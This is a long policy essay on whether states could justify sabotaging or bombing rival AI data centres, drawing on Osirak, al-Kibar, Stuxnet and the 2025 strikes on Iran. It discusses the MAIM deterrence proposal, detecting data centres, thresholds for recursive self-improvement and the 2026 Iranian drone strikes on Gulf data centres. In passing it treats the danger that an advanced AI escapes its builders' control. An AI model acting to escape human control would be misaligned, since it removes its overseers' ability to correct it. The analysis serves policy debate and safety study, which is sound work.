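Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the three call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that continued its project and was sabotaged would lose no more than one that gave its project up.

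The Begin doctrine is the nearest thing to a test of this last objection, since Israel announced it just after bombing Osirak. Syria still began building a reactor in secret about twenty years later. When Israel destroyed it, Syria was left roughly where it would have been if it had never started. Iran also carried on, in plants that it dispersed and buried. Nobody can count the governments that never began a nuclear program because they feared a raid, so we can't conclude that the threat failed everywhere. But those that carried on behaved as Rehman and his colleagues would predict.

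Hendrycks and Khoja have two replies. One is that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. Rivals can start with mild sabotage and step it up, and they can push the builder towards safer methods by tying the severe threats to the riskiest ones. The builder must also spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. This reply is reasonable, and Stuxnet offers some support for mild sabotage, since Iran went on enriching uranium where inspectors could see it.

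The other reply is that a state which hardens its project and ignores demands for openness confirms its belligerent intentions and makes stronger action justifiable. The nuclear cases count against this reply. After Osirak, any government with a facility to protect had reason to bury it or scatter its parts, whether it wanted weapons or feared an attack by someone who wrongly thought it did. If rivals treat such protection as proof of belligerent intentions, they will misjudge states that are only guarding against sabotage.

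A related difficulty is that a saboteur who wants to send a warning has to give up some of the deniability that makes sabotage attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. They also want early sabotage to tell a rival that it has gone too far. But the engineers at Natanz thought for some time that they had bad luck or faulty parts, so they could not take the sabotage as a warning.

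Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about premature attacks by saying that bad intelligence would cause conflict in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but Shue's objection to preventive war was that a general permission to strike first gives each side a new reason to fear the other, and a doctrine that presents sabotage as normal self-defence gives that kind of permission. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that announced steps and open data centres reduce the fear by more than the permission raises it, and that governments will not accept inspection until rivals can put pressure on them. Iran's history gives mixed support to the second claim. Iran agreed to much closer inspection in 2015, after years of sabotage and sanctions, but shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants after the 2025 bombing.

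Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, the justification for sabotage mostly disappears, because neither country is about to dominate the other. In 2026 Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, proposed resilience as the alternative. A government that expects to withstand a rival's use of advanced AI has less reason to attack the rival's data centres, and it can prepare without knowing how far the rival has got. Resilience appeals only to people who think the danger is survivable, and Yudkowsky does not think it is.

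### What Stokes recommended and what the press reported

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. In its published summary, he does not judge whether AGI will arrive, but asks how the United States and China would behave if it were imminent or already here. Besides the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, he recommends preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first, and diplomatic channels with China on AI. The summary does not mention bombing, Osirak or Iran.

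At an online event on 3 September covered by the South China Morning Post, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify military strikes. According to the newspaper, his report asks the government to consider such strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on that story. It also quotes a passage in which Stokes discusses how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on "the final option", missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

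In these quotations, Stokes describes what a lagging state could do and ranks the options by danger. He asks officials to study bombing but does not recommend it in any of the quotations, although TechRadar's headline suggests that he does. Both outlets also report that he considers AGI inevitable, which his summary contradicts.

Asking officials to study an attack is still a serious step, because a government with a list of targets and weapons ready can attack sooner, and with less debate, than one without. But an exercise might also convince officials that an attack would fail. Stokes's suggestion about intelligence is also a good one in light of al-Kibar, since Bush and Olmert saw much the same evidence in 2007 and disagreed about how much was enough. A government that settles its standard of proof beforehand will find it harder to lower it when frightened.

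His remark that cyberattacks might not provoke much retaliation is consistent with Stuxnet, to which Iran reacted quietly, at least in public. At the event, though, he cited the early nuclear age in general as his precedent, when policymakers learned the science and then based policy on it.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that striking data centres over how China "might or might not" use them would be "the height of recklessness". His objection is close to Grotius's, but adds the danger of war between nuclear powers. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that once a government can label another country's supercomputers, chip plants or power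 grids a strategic threat, no such system anywhere is secure.

### The analogy, step by step

Behind these proposals is an argument that also served, with small changes, for Osirak and for Iran:

1. A foreign project would give its owner a power that others could not safely live with.
2. After some point nobody could stop it.
3. Until then it depends on a few facilities that outsiders can find and break.
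4. Breaking them would do less harm than letting the project succeed.
5. Nothing short of force would work in time.
6. So a threatened state may disable them.

The first step is harder to establish for AI. People have known since 1945 what a nuclear bomb does, and the disputes over Iraq and Iran were about whether and when they would have one. Nobody has seen what a state can do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to bring complete dominance. Stokes, writing about AGI, thinks a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. Two people can therefore agree about what is happening inside a data centre and disagree about whether it threatens anyone.

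The danger that the builders lose control has no counterpart in the nuclear cases. Walzer's test requires that the enemy plainly intend to injure you, and a government whose AI escapes its control may intend no injury. Luban's exception fits a little better, since it requires only that the target's own deliberate acts make the threat grave, and starting a recursion would be deliberate. But the builder would be among the first victims, so a government that came to believe its AI might escape would have its own reason to stop. Saddam had no comparable reason to give up seeking a bomb. An attacker who claims that talking is useless therefore has more to prove than Israel had in 1981.

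Israel argued that it had to bomb Osirak before Iraq loaded the reactor's fuel, because a later strike would spread radioactive fallout. A data centre holds nothing radioactive, so an attacker has no such reason to strike early. Advocates of sabotage instead treat the start of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems begin improving AI, as the deadline. It is hard to know when that has begun, a problem Israel did not face with a reactor it could photograph.

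The third step looks more favourable for data centres than for the models trained in them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, which makes them more like Osirak than Fordow. But a trained model is a set of files, which its owner can copy to another building far more easily than Iran could move its containers of uranium. The researchers also keep what they have learned. An attack might stop the next training run without removing the model from the last one, and if it persuaded the owner to move the work somewhere secret, that would be another case of displacement.

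The stakes differ most at the fourth step. The worst that followed the attacks on nuclear programmes was a regional war, whereas China and the United States could each destroy the other. That raises *B* in the earlier formula, the expected deaths from backlash, so much that an attack that would be easy to justify against Iraq might be unjustifiable against China. It may also explain why advocates keep proposing covert sabotage, which they hope a nuclear power would overlook.

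On the fifth step, attackers in the nuclear cases had to explain why inspections were not enough. AI has no such inspections and no treaty to break. Defenders of force can argue that this leaves fewer peaceful means to try, while critics can reply that states have not yet tried the obvious one, creating an inspection system, which is similar to the lesson Walzer drew from Osirak.

The nuclear cases also differ from AI in who would attack whom. Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons and attacked countries that did not, so neither had to ask whether the same rule would license an attack on itself. In AI, the leading country is the natural target. IAPS assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage, and adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified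 in bombing American data centres to preserve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja can consistently say yes, at least for sabotage in response to an American bid for dominance, because their scheme is mutual. An American official who claimed the right to strike a Chinese project but denied China the same right would have to show that the United States can be trusted with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja start from the premise that other states cannot accept such assurances.

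## What an attacker would have to know about an AI project

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that any threatened state may sabotage a rival's AI project. The threatened state's leaders would then have to decide which projects are threats. The evidence in the nuclear cases was often bad or secret, but it concerned things that outsiders could recognise and count. A foreign observer can also find a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but mostly has to guess what the engineers inside are training and what the result will be able to do.

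### Watching a reactor and watching a data centre

American analysts could identify the building at al-Kibar because Syria had copied a North Korean reactor that had already made plutonium for bombs, though the CIA still had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. A reactor needs fuel, which inspectors can weigh and trace. Power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, so when inspectors found Iran holding uranium enriched to 60 per cent, they learned something about what Iran could do next. Loading the fuel is also visible, and an attacker that wants to avoid fallout knows it must strike before then.

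Large data centres are easy enough to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre must be for the enforcers of an AI treaty to miss it, measuring size in Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

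Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government might be able to hide a site of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is probably true of the largest sites, but too confident about smaller ones.

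An attacker could find a data centre without learning what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may reveal whether a centre is running, because constant computing and cooling keep its temperature nearly steady all day. Electricity records have a similar limit, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw heavy power around the clock. None of these methods can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The operator can switch from one to the other by running different software, whereas Syria could not have quickly turned its reactor into a power station.

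Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. The comparison works well for tracking, because very few companies can make the chips, but it is a poor guide to intentions. Ordinary power stations can't use uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas the chips that could train a dangerous system also run ordinary chatbots.

Inspections could close much of this gap. IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant against its design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests similar checks for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips in a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could police declared sites with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work the operator says it did. They consider finding undeclared sites the hardest part. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope AI programs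 might one day read a company's code on site and report only whether the company is building a destabilising model, though they call this idea speculative.

Until governments agree to inspections, an attacker would depend on spying, which might work well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Engineers' private messages would be much better evidence than photographs of a building from above. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. If so, China could have better grounds for attacking an American project than the United States would have for attacking a Chinese one. But Arnold also expects governments to spread false information about their progress.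 And an attacker could hardly publish stolen messages without exposing its source. The risk of exposing a source was probably one of Israel's reasons for not going to the IAEA about al-Kibar.

### Four things to prove

An attacker would have to show that a rival is building a dangerous system, that the system is close to completion, that the rival would misuse it or lose control of it, and that an attack would stop the project. The table applies corresponding tests to the four nuclear cases, using the evidence now public, not just what the attackers had at the time.

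| Test | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Stuxnet | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the target a source of bomb material? | Doubtful, as the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium | Yes | Potentially, though Iran said it was making fuel | Yes, with uranium already at 60 per cent |
| Was a bomb near? | No | No, though the reactor was nearly ready | No | The material was weeks away, but American analysts saw no decision to build a weapon |
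| Would the owner have used it? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did the attack stop the programme? | It destroyed the reactor, and a secret programme followed | Apparently, though the fuel stayed hidden | No | Unsettled, as the uranium is missing |

Al-Kibar is the strongest case, because Syria was building a plutonium reactor and never rebuilt it. None of the attackers publicly proved that the country it attacked would use a bomb. They relied on hostile statements, past wars and the size of the possible harm. Most people would accept some of that as relevant, but it is much weaker evidence than a count of centrifuges.

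Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on what it can do, and its makers may not know that beforehand, whereas the engineers at al-Kibar knew what a graphite reactor would produce. Abecassis argues in his MIRI essay that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. Further training or better tools can also make a finished model considerably more capable in ways its developers did not foresee. A spy who read every message in the laboratory would therefore learn what the engineers expected, which might be wrong.

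Judging how near a dangerous system is may be harder still. Before the 2025 strikes the IAEA could estimate Iran's monthly output of enriched uranium, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less money and using much less hardware than American companies did on their leading models. R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it is racing ahead.

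Independent testers can't settle the question either. METR, a research organisation, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people would need to do them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, when it published a post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it said its new estimates were not robust. Better tests might fix this, but for now the best-known public measure of AI progress is unreliable for the strongest models. The makers of the models METR tests also cooperate with it, which a government hiding a project would not do.

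An attacker that feared misuse would need to know its rival's plans. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure countries that fear it would use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They point out that a rival might be unsure whether AI can give a country such dominance at all, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether the United States would use it that way. They object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who think states cannot trust one another on this, never consider how a country might build trust. A government could, for example, make public commitments, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions its AI systems follow.

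Patell and Guest also explain why such promises may fail. A government's aims can change when its leaders change, and may change again once it has unprecedented power. But that makes hostile plans as hard to prove as peaceful ones. An attacker's claim that the rival might turn aggressive later would apply to every government.

An attacker could also easily mistake a company's plans for its government's. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers took it as a sign of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. The mistake would be understandable, since the American government has awarded contracts for military AI to several of the leading companies. Iraq's reactor and Iran's centrifuges belonged to the state, so attackers did not have to work out whose intentions mattered.

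An attacker that feared loss of control over an AI project would not need to know what its developers intended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think people will probably lose control of a full-speed intelligence recursion if they start one with the best existing safeguards, because those safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. These are serious reasons, but they support a forecast, which no inspector could confirm inside a particular data centre. They also want the acceptable risk kept close to the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the Manhattan Project's first atomic test, which he would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million.

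That is a sensible limit for people deciding whether to run their own experiment. If foreign governments could attack whenever they thought the risk was higher, they could attack almost any advanced project on suspicion. The builder should have to show that its project is safe, but its failure to do so doesn't justify bombing the project. An attacker must also meet a burden of proof, because its bombs will certainly do harm.

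Finally, the attacker would have to know that the attack would work. Abecassis notes that engineers track a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would probably notice sabotage and could go back to a saved copy. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments in a crisis. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he has yet to see sabotage halt development. He admits that these were games and that there were few of them.

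Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, which is a more modest aim than Abecassis's objection supposes. They think that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. But to predict how long an attack would delay a project, an attacker would need to know how many chips the project could draw on elsewhere, where its owner keeps copies of the model, and whether the government would respond by giving all the surviving chips to one laboratory. In Iran, the length of the delay was in dispute even after the bombing.

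### The recursion threshold and its critics

Threats work better when the other side knows what would trigger them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the red line that would trigger sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the idea with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. Hendrycks has written that rivals could detect a recursion and disrupt it.

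Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that AI development has no event as visible and unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war, which strategists call salami slicing. They add in a footnote that countries without a recognised right to nuclear weapons also face a quite clear red line, which is building one. In practice that line has been less clear, as the 2025 dispute over Iran's intentions showed.

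Still, the AI threshold is blurrier. Delaney's later review for IAPS calls recursion "fuzzy and continuous", since AI systems are taking over research gradually. The companies' own figures fit this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

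Neither company had reached full autonomy, so neither had crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. But if the share of work that AI leads can rise this much in half a year, a rival that waits for 100 per cent may act too late, and it would need some reason for choosing a lower threshold such as 50. It would also be relying on the companies' own figures. The companies now have some reason to exaggerate, because investors and customers like to hear about progress. If a published percentage could bring an attack, they would have a strong reason to lower it or stop publishing it.

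Abecassis thinks that the recursion line comes too late even if rivals can see it. By then the builder already has AI systems capable of automated research, and it may be only a short step from using them for ordinary software to using them to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks that setting the line at the skills that make a recursion possible would not help much, because training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, so the line would have to cover most advanced models.

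Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a recursion unless it can detect one, and it may need inspections to do that. Abecassis suggests that the state could avoid this problem only by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail. Economic sanctions, which helped bring Iran to its 2015 agreement, may be a milder way out, since a state can impose them without seeing inside a data centre.

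Arnold objects mainly that a breakthrough might arrive before spies understood it, and that the work may go on in a dozen laboratories, each with several sites. A government that feared being too late might attack on weak evidence, which brings back the mutual fear that Shue described. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself, but their scheme depends on detection, so poor detection weakens it too.

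Stokes's report for CNAS does not oppose every kind of intervention, but it warns that AGI may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable". It recommends that American officials develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* names "threshold observability" as one of the first places where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

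Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that a red line need not be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russian pilots stay cautious near NATO countries even though NATO has never said exactly what would make it shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" is too vague, and want governments to keep talking so that the lines become clearer over time.

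This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs a sharp line, but a poor guide to when an attack is justified. A vague law works because a court decides afterwards whether someone broke it, and the accused can argue back. Here the state that feels threatened would decide for itself, before any hearing, which is what governments objected to in 1981. Vagueness might keep a rival cautious, but the state that attacked would still owe everyone else an explanation of what the rival had done.

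Abecassis would rather set the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, once inspections exist to support them. The disagreement is partly about how much harmless activity to forbid. A line at large data centres is easy to monitor, but most of what happens in them threatens nobody.

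### How often a warning would be wrong

Outsiders can seldom see what an AI project is for, so an attacker would have to rely on warning signs such as unusual chip purchases, new secrecy or intercepted messages. Even good signs can produce false alarms when the danger is rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence agency watches 2,000 AI projects, of which 20 are dangerous. Its warning system flags 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the other 1,980. It flags 18 dangerous projects and 99 others, so even with a system this accurate, only about 15 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous.

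| Truly dangerous projects among 2,000 | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1 in 100) | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 200 (1 in 10) | 180 | 90 | 67% |

If 1 project in 10 is dangerous, the same warning is right two times out of three. The warning system is equally good in both rows, so the difference comes only from how common dangerous projects are.

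Only a few projects in the world could attempt a recursion, so a real agency would not have 2,000 candidates. The same arithmetic works for one project if it starts from how likely the agency thought the danger was before the warning. An agency that started at 1 per cent should now think the danger is 15 per cent likely. To reach 90 per cent, the certainty that Dipert wants before a state strikes first, it would have to have started at 1 in 3.

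In the first example, reducing false alarms would help the agency much more than catching every dangerous project. If it caught all 20 dangerous projects instead of 18, the chance that a flagged project was dangerous would rise only to 17 per cent. If it still caught 18 but cut its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 48 per cent. So an agency that wants to avoid attacking harmless projects should study how ordinary companies behave, to learn the innocent reasons for a chip order or a new security fence.

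A second warning also helps if it is independent. Suppose another agency, with the same error rates, checks the 117 flagged projects by a completely different method. About 77 per cent of the projects it also flags would be dangerous. But if both agencies are reacting to the same large order of chips, the second warning adds little. Arnold's cloud-computing project would produce false warnings from satellite images, customs records and financial analysis, because all three would correctly reflect the same purchase.

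If a dangerous project is expected to kill everyone, a 15 per cent chance that a flagged project is dangerous is often far more than enough to act on in an expected-harm calculation. That is a strong reason to do something, but a weaker reason to bomb. An attacker that struck every flagged project would make six or seven attacks for each dangerous project it hit, and each attack might start a war with a nuclear power. A warning that is usually wrong can still justify a demand for inspection, where a mistake would cause embarrassment and the loss of some secrets. Attacking the flagged projects would also not make anybody safe, because the warning system would miss 2 of the 20 dangerous ones.

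Nobody can measure the starting figure for AI, the share of projects that are dangerous. Countries have run reactors for decades, and analysts know which designs have served weapons programmes. No AI project has yet done what Yudkowsky or Hendrycks fears, so analysts have no record from which to estimate how many would, or how often a warning would be right. Yudkowsky thinks almost any sufficiently advanced project is dangerous, so he would expect few false alarms and need little evidence beyond a very large training cluster. Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that one country will pull decisively ahead, would start with a much lower figure. Given the same warning, governments holding these two views could reach opposite decisions, and both could justify their calculations.

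## How other states might react to an attack on AI facilities

A government that attacked a foreign AI project would have to justify the attack to other governments, most of which would know even less about the project than it did. The four attacks on nuclear programmes offer some guide to how those governments would respond, because official reactions to them differed so much.

The table shows how each attack was received, along with six conditions that might explain these differences. The last column is a guess about a hypothetical case in which one state bombs a company's AI data centre in another country in peacetime and says it feared what the company was training there.

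| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Stuxnet, around 2010 | Iran, June 2025 | Commercial AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the target state broken its duties? | No | Yes, it hid a reactor | Yes, it defied the Security Council | Yes, according to the IAEA's board | No treaty sets any |
| Was the target secret? | No | Yes | No | Mostly not | No |
| Was the target state isolated? | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
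| How many people died? | 4 | None in early reports | None known | At least 224 in Iran, later over 1,000 | Perhaps few in the building, but many if war followed |
| Did the attacker admit it? | Within two days | After ten years | Never | At once | Probably, if it used bombs |
| Did powerful states approve? | No | The United States let it happen | The United States apparently took part | The United States joined in, and the G7 backed Israel | Only the attacker's allies, if anyone |
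| Reception | Almost universal condemnation | Near silence | Near silence | Divided | Probably harsh |

### What went with a mild reception

Other governments seem to have said less about attacks that nobody claimed, which are easier to ignore. They said almost nothing about al-Kibar and Stuxnet, which were unclaimed at the time, but responded with speeches and formal statements to Osirak and the 2025 Iran strikes, which Israel announced.

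Whether a state admits an attack does not determine how other states react. Israel admitted both the Osirak attack and its 2025 strikes on Iran, but almost every government condemned the first, while the G7 responded to the second by affirming Israel's right to defend itself. This time the target was in breach of its nuclear obligations, and the United States supported Israel. Because both were true at once, the cases cannot show which mattered more. Governments can publicly cite a breach as their reason for supporting an attack, but few would admit to supporting it because an ally carried it out.

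Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where a war with Iran could spread, condemned the 2025 attack despite the breach. Their reaction suggests a seventh condition, whether the attack endangers countries outside the dispute. This condition may matter more than the other six when the target is a data centre.

Death tolls explain very little of how other states reacted to these attacks. Early counts of deaths in Iran in June 2025 were more than fifty times the toll at Osirak, yet other states reacted more harshly to the Osirak raid. Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, would spare lives in an attack, but it probably would not make other states much more forgiving of the attacker.

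Four cases are too few to test six conditions, so the comparison is more useful for showing which excuses an attacker could not offer for bombing a data centre.

### The last column

Other states could defend a country whose data centre had been bombed without the embarrassment of defending Syria in 2007, because no treaty bans building advanced AI and the country would have broken no commitment. The attacker could justify the strike only by the danger the facility posed, and hardly anyone accepted that justification when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981.

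Commercial data centres are also fairly open, since companies announce them and sell their services. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon says it operates in 39 regions but does not usually disclose how many data centres it has. Outsiders also cannot see what the machines are computing. Most governments would probably see this as ordinary business secrecy, even if an attacker called it concealment. A government laboratory in an unannounced bunker would look much more like al-Kibar, and other states might react less harshly to an attack on it.

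Al-Kibar had no customers, whereas Amazon's data centres run services for government departments, universities and businesses in many countries. If a strike cut off users in twenty countries, each of their governments would have its own complaint, whatever it thought of the owner. A site that only trains models serves no outside users, so bombing it would harm fewer foreigners. But the attacker would have to know that the site did nothing else, which outsiders can seldom establish.

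The most likely targets belong to the United States and China. Modern War Institute expects both countries to keep most of their data centres at home, where only the most aggressive attackers would strike them. Neither country is isolated as Syria was in 2007. Each can also veto any Security Council resolution, whether it is the attacker or the victim, so the Council would probably adopt nothing, and its inaction would be very weak evidence of what governments thought. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, would be a better guide to their views, as it was in November 1981.

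Other states would probably react harshly, but this is still a guess, because fear also keeps governments quiet. A small country that trades heavily with both the United States and China might say as little as possible if one bombed the other. Its silence would not amount to consent, just as governments' silence after al-Kibar did not.

The table covers reactions to a bombing, which is hard to deny. Other states might react as quietly to covert sabotage of a training run as they did to Stuxnet, especially if nobody died and the owner preferred not to discuss it. But Iran was under sanctions at the time, and many governments were glad to see its centrifuges fail. More governments would side with an American or Chinese company.

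An attacker could avoid striking a nuclear power's own territory by attacking a data centre abroad. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the computers a state relies on may be in neutral countries, so attacks on them could spread a war. A state that feared American AI might find a data centre in the Gulf much easier to hit than one in the United States. It would run less risk of nuclear retaliation, but it would be bombing a country that had neither built the AI nor threatened anyone.

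### The strikes in the Gulf

Something like this has already happened, though for a different reason. Iranian drones damaged the three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

The attack left millions of residents of Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances on their phones, according to a Guardian report quoted by the journalist Roman Kutuzov. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. AP described the disruption as local and limited compared with the worldwide outages caused by software faults.

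Iran then made its threats more specific, in a sequence that the newsletter Memorandum's *How Iran Weaponized AI Infrastructure Against The U.S* sets out:

- On 11 March a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region as new targets.
- On 1 April the Guards named 18 companies, including Apple and Meta, as legitimate targets and warned their employees to evacuate.
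- Two days later a spokesman released a video threatening Stargate, a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Nvidia.

The threat to Stargate seems to have been conditional. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Guards threatened to hit the campus if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. In July the Guards said they had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain in response to American strikes on the construction site of Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported the claim, but the Guards are its only source.

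### How governments and companies responded

The Security Council adopted a resolution on 11 March, ten days after the first drone attacks. Bahrain drafted it on behalf of the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan, and Middle East Eye (2026) reports that 135 countries sponsored it. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for it. Russia and China abstained because the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, according to AFP (2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council. The Council rejected a Russian draft that called on all sides to de-escalate.

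In Resolution 2817, the Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on the seven countries and determined that they broke international law. It also deplored the targeting of civilian objects, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). This was an unusually strong and quick response, but data centres were a small part of what provoked it. During the war, Iran also hit gas facilities in Qatar, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026). The governments that sponsored the resolution were objecting to the whole campaign, and we can't tell how many would have sponsored it over strikes on Amazon's data centres alone.

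The companies mostly dealt with the practical consequences. Amazon waived its charges in the Emirates for all of March, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all declined to comment on security at their sites in the region, according to Memorandum. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the damaged data centres were still offline in mid-September, and that OpenAI, which Emirati and American officials had announced as the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus, had still not signed a lease. Other investors were still putting money into data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman, according to Modern War Institute.

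### Why a reprisal is weak evidence

The Gulf strikes were reprisals, made during a war in return for earlier attacks. Brookings notes that the Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, though UNIDIR found no public information that could confirm this. Whether or not the claim was true, no government had to say whether fear of a future AI system justifies an attack, which is the question a preventive strike would raise.

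The countries Iran hit also had an unusually simple grievance, because they had not launched the attack of 28 February. They would have protested whatever the drones had struck. China or the United States would also have a grievance if someone bombed its data centres, but the attacker would accuse it of causing the danger, and some governments might partly agree.

Iran was also a weak and unpopular attacker. The Council did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that Iran was answering. Analysts quoted by The Washington Times say that the United States had also attacked data centres in the region. The newspaper reports that a strike early in the war hit one that handled most of the Guards' pay. If the analysts are right, the Council condemned Iran for attacks that included data centres but did not mention American attacks on the same kind of target. Because both have a veto, the United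 States and China could expect similar protection in the Council if either struck a foreign AI project, but that protection would not show that governments approved.

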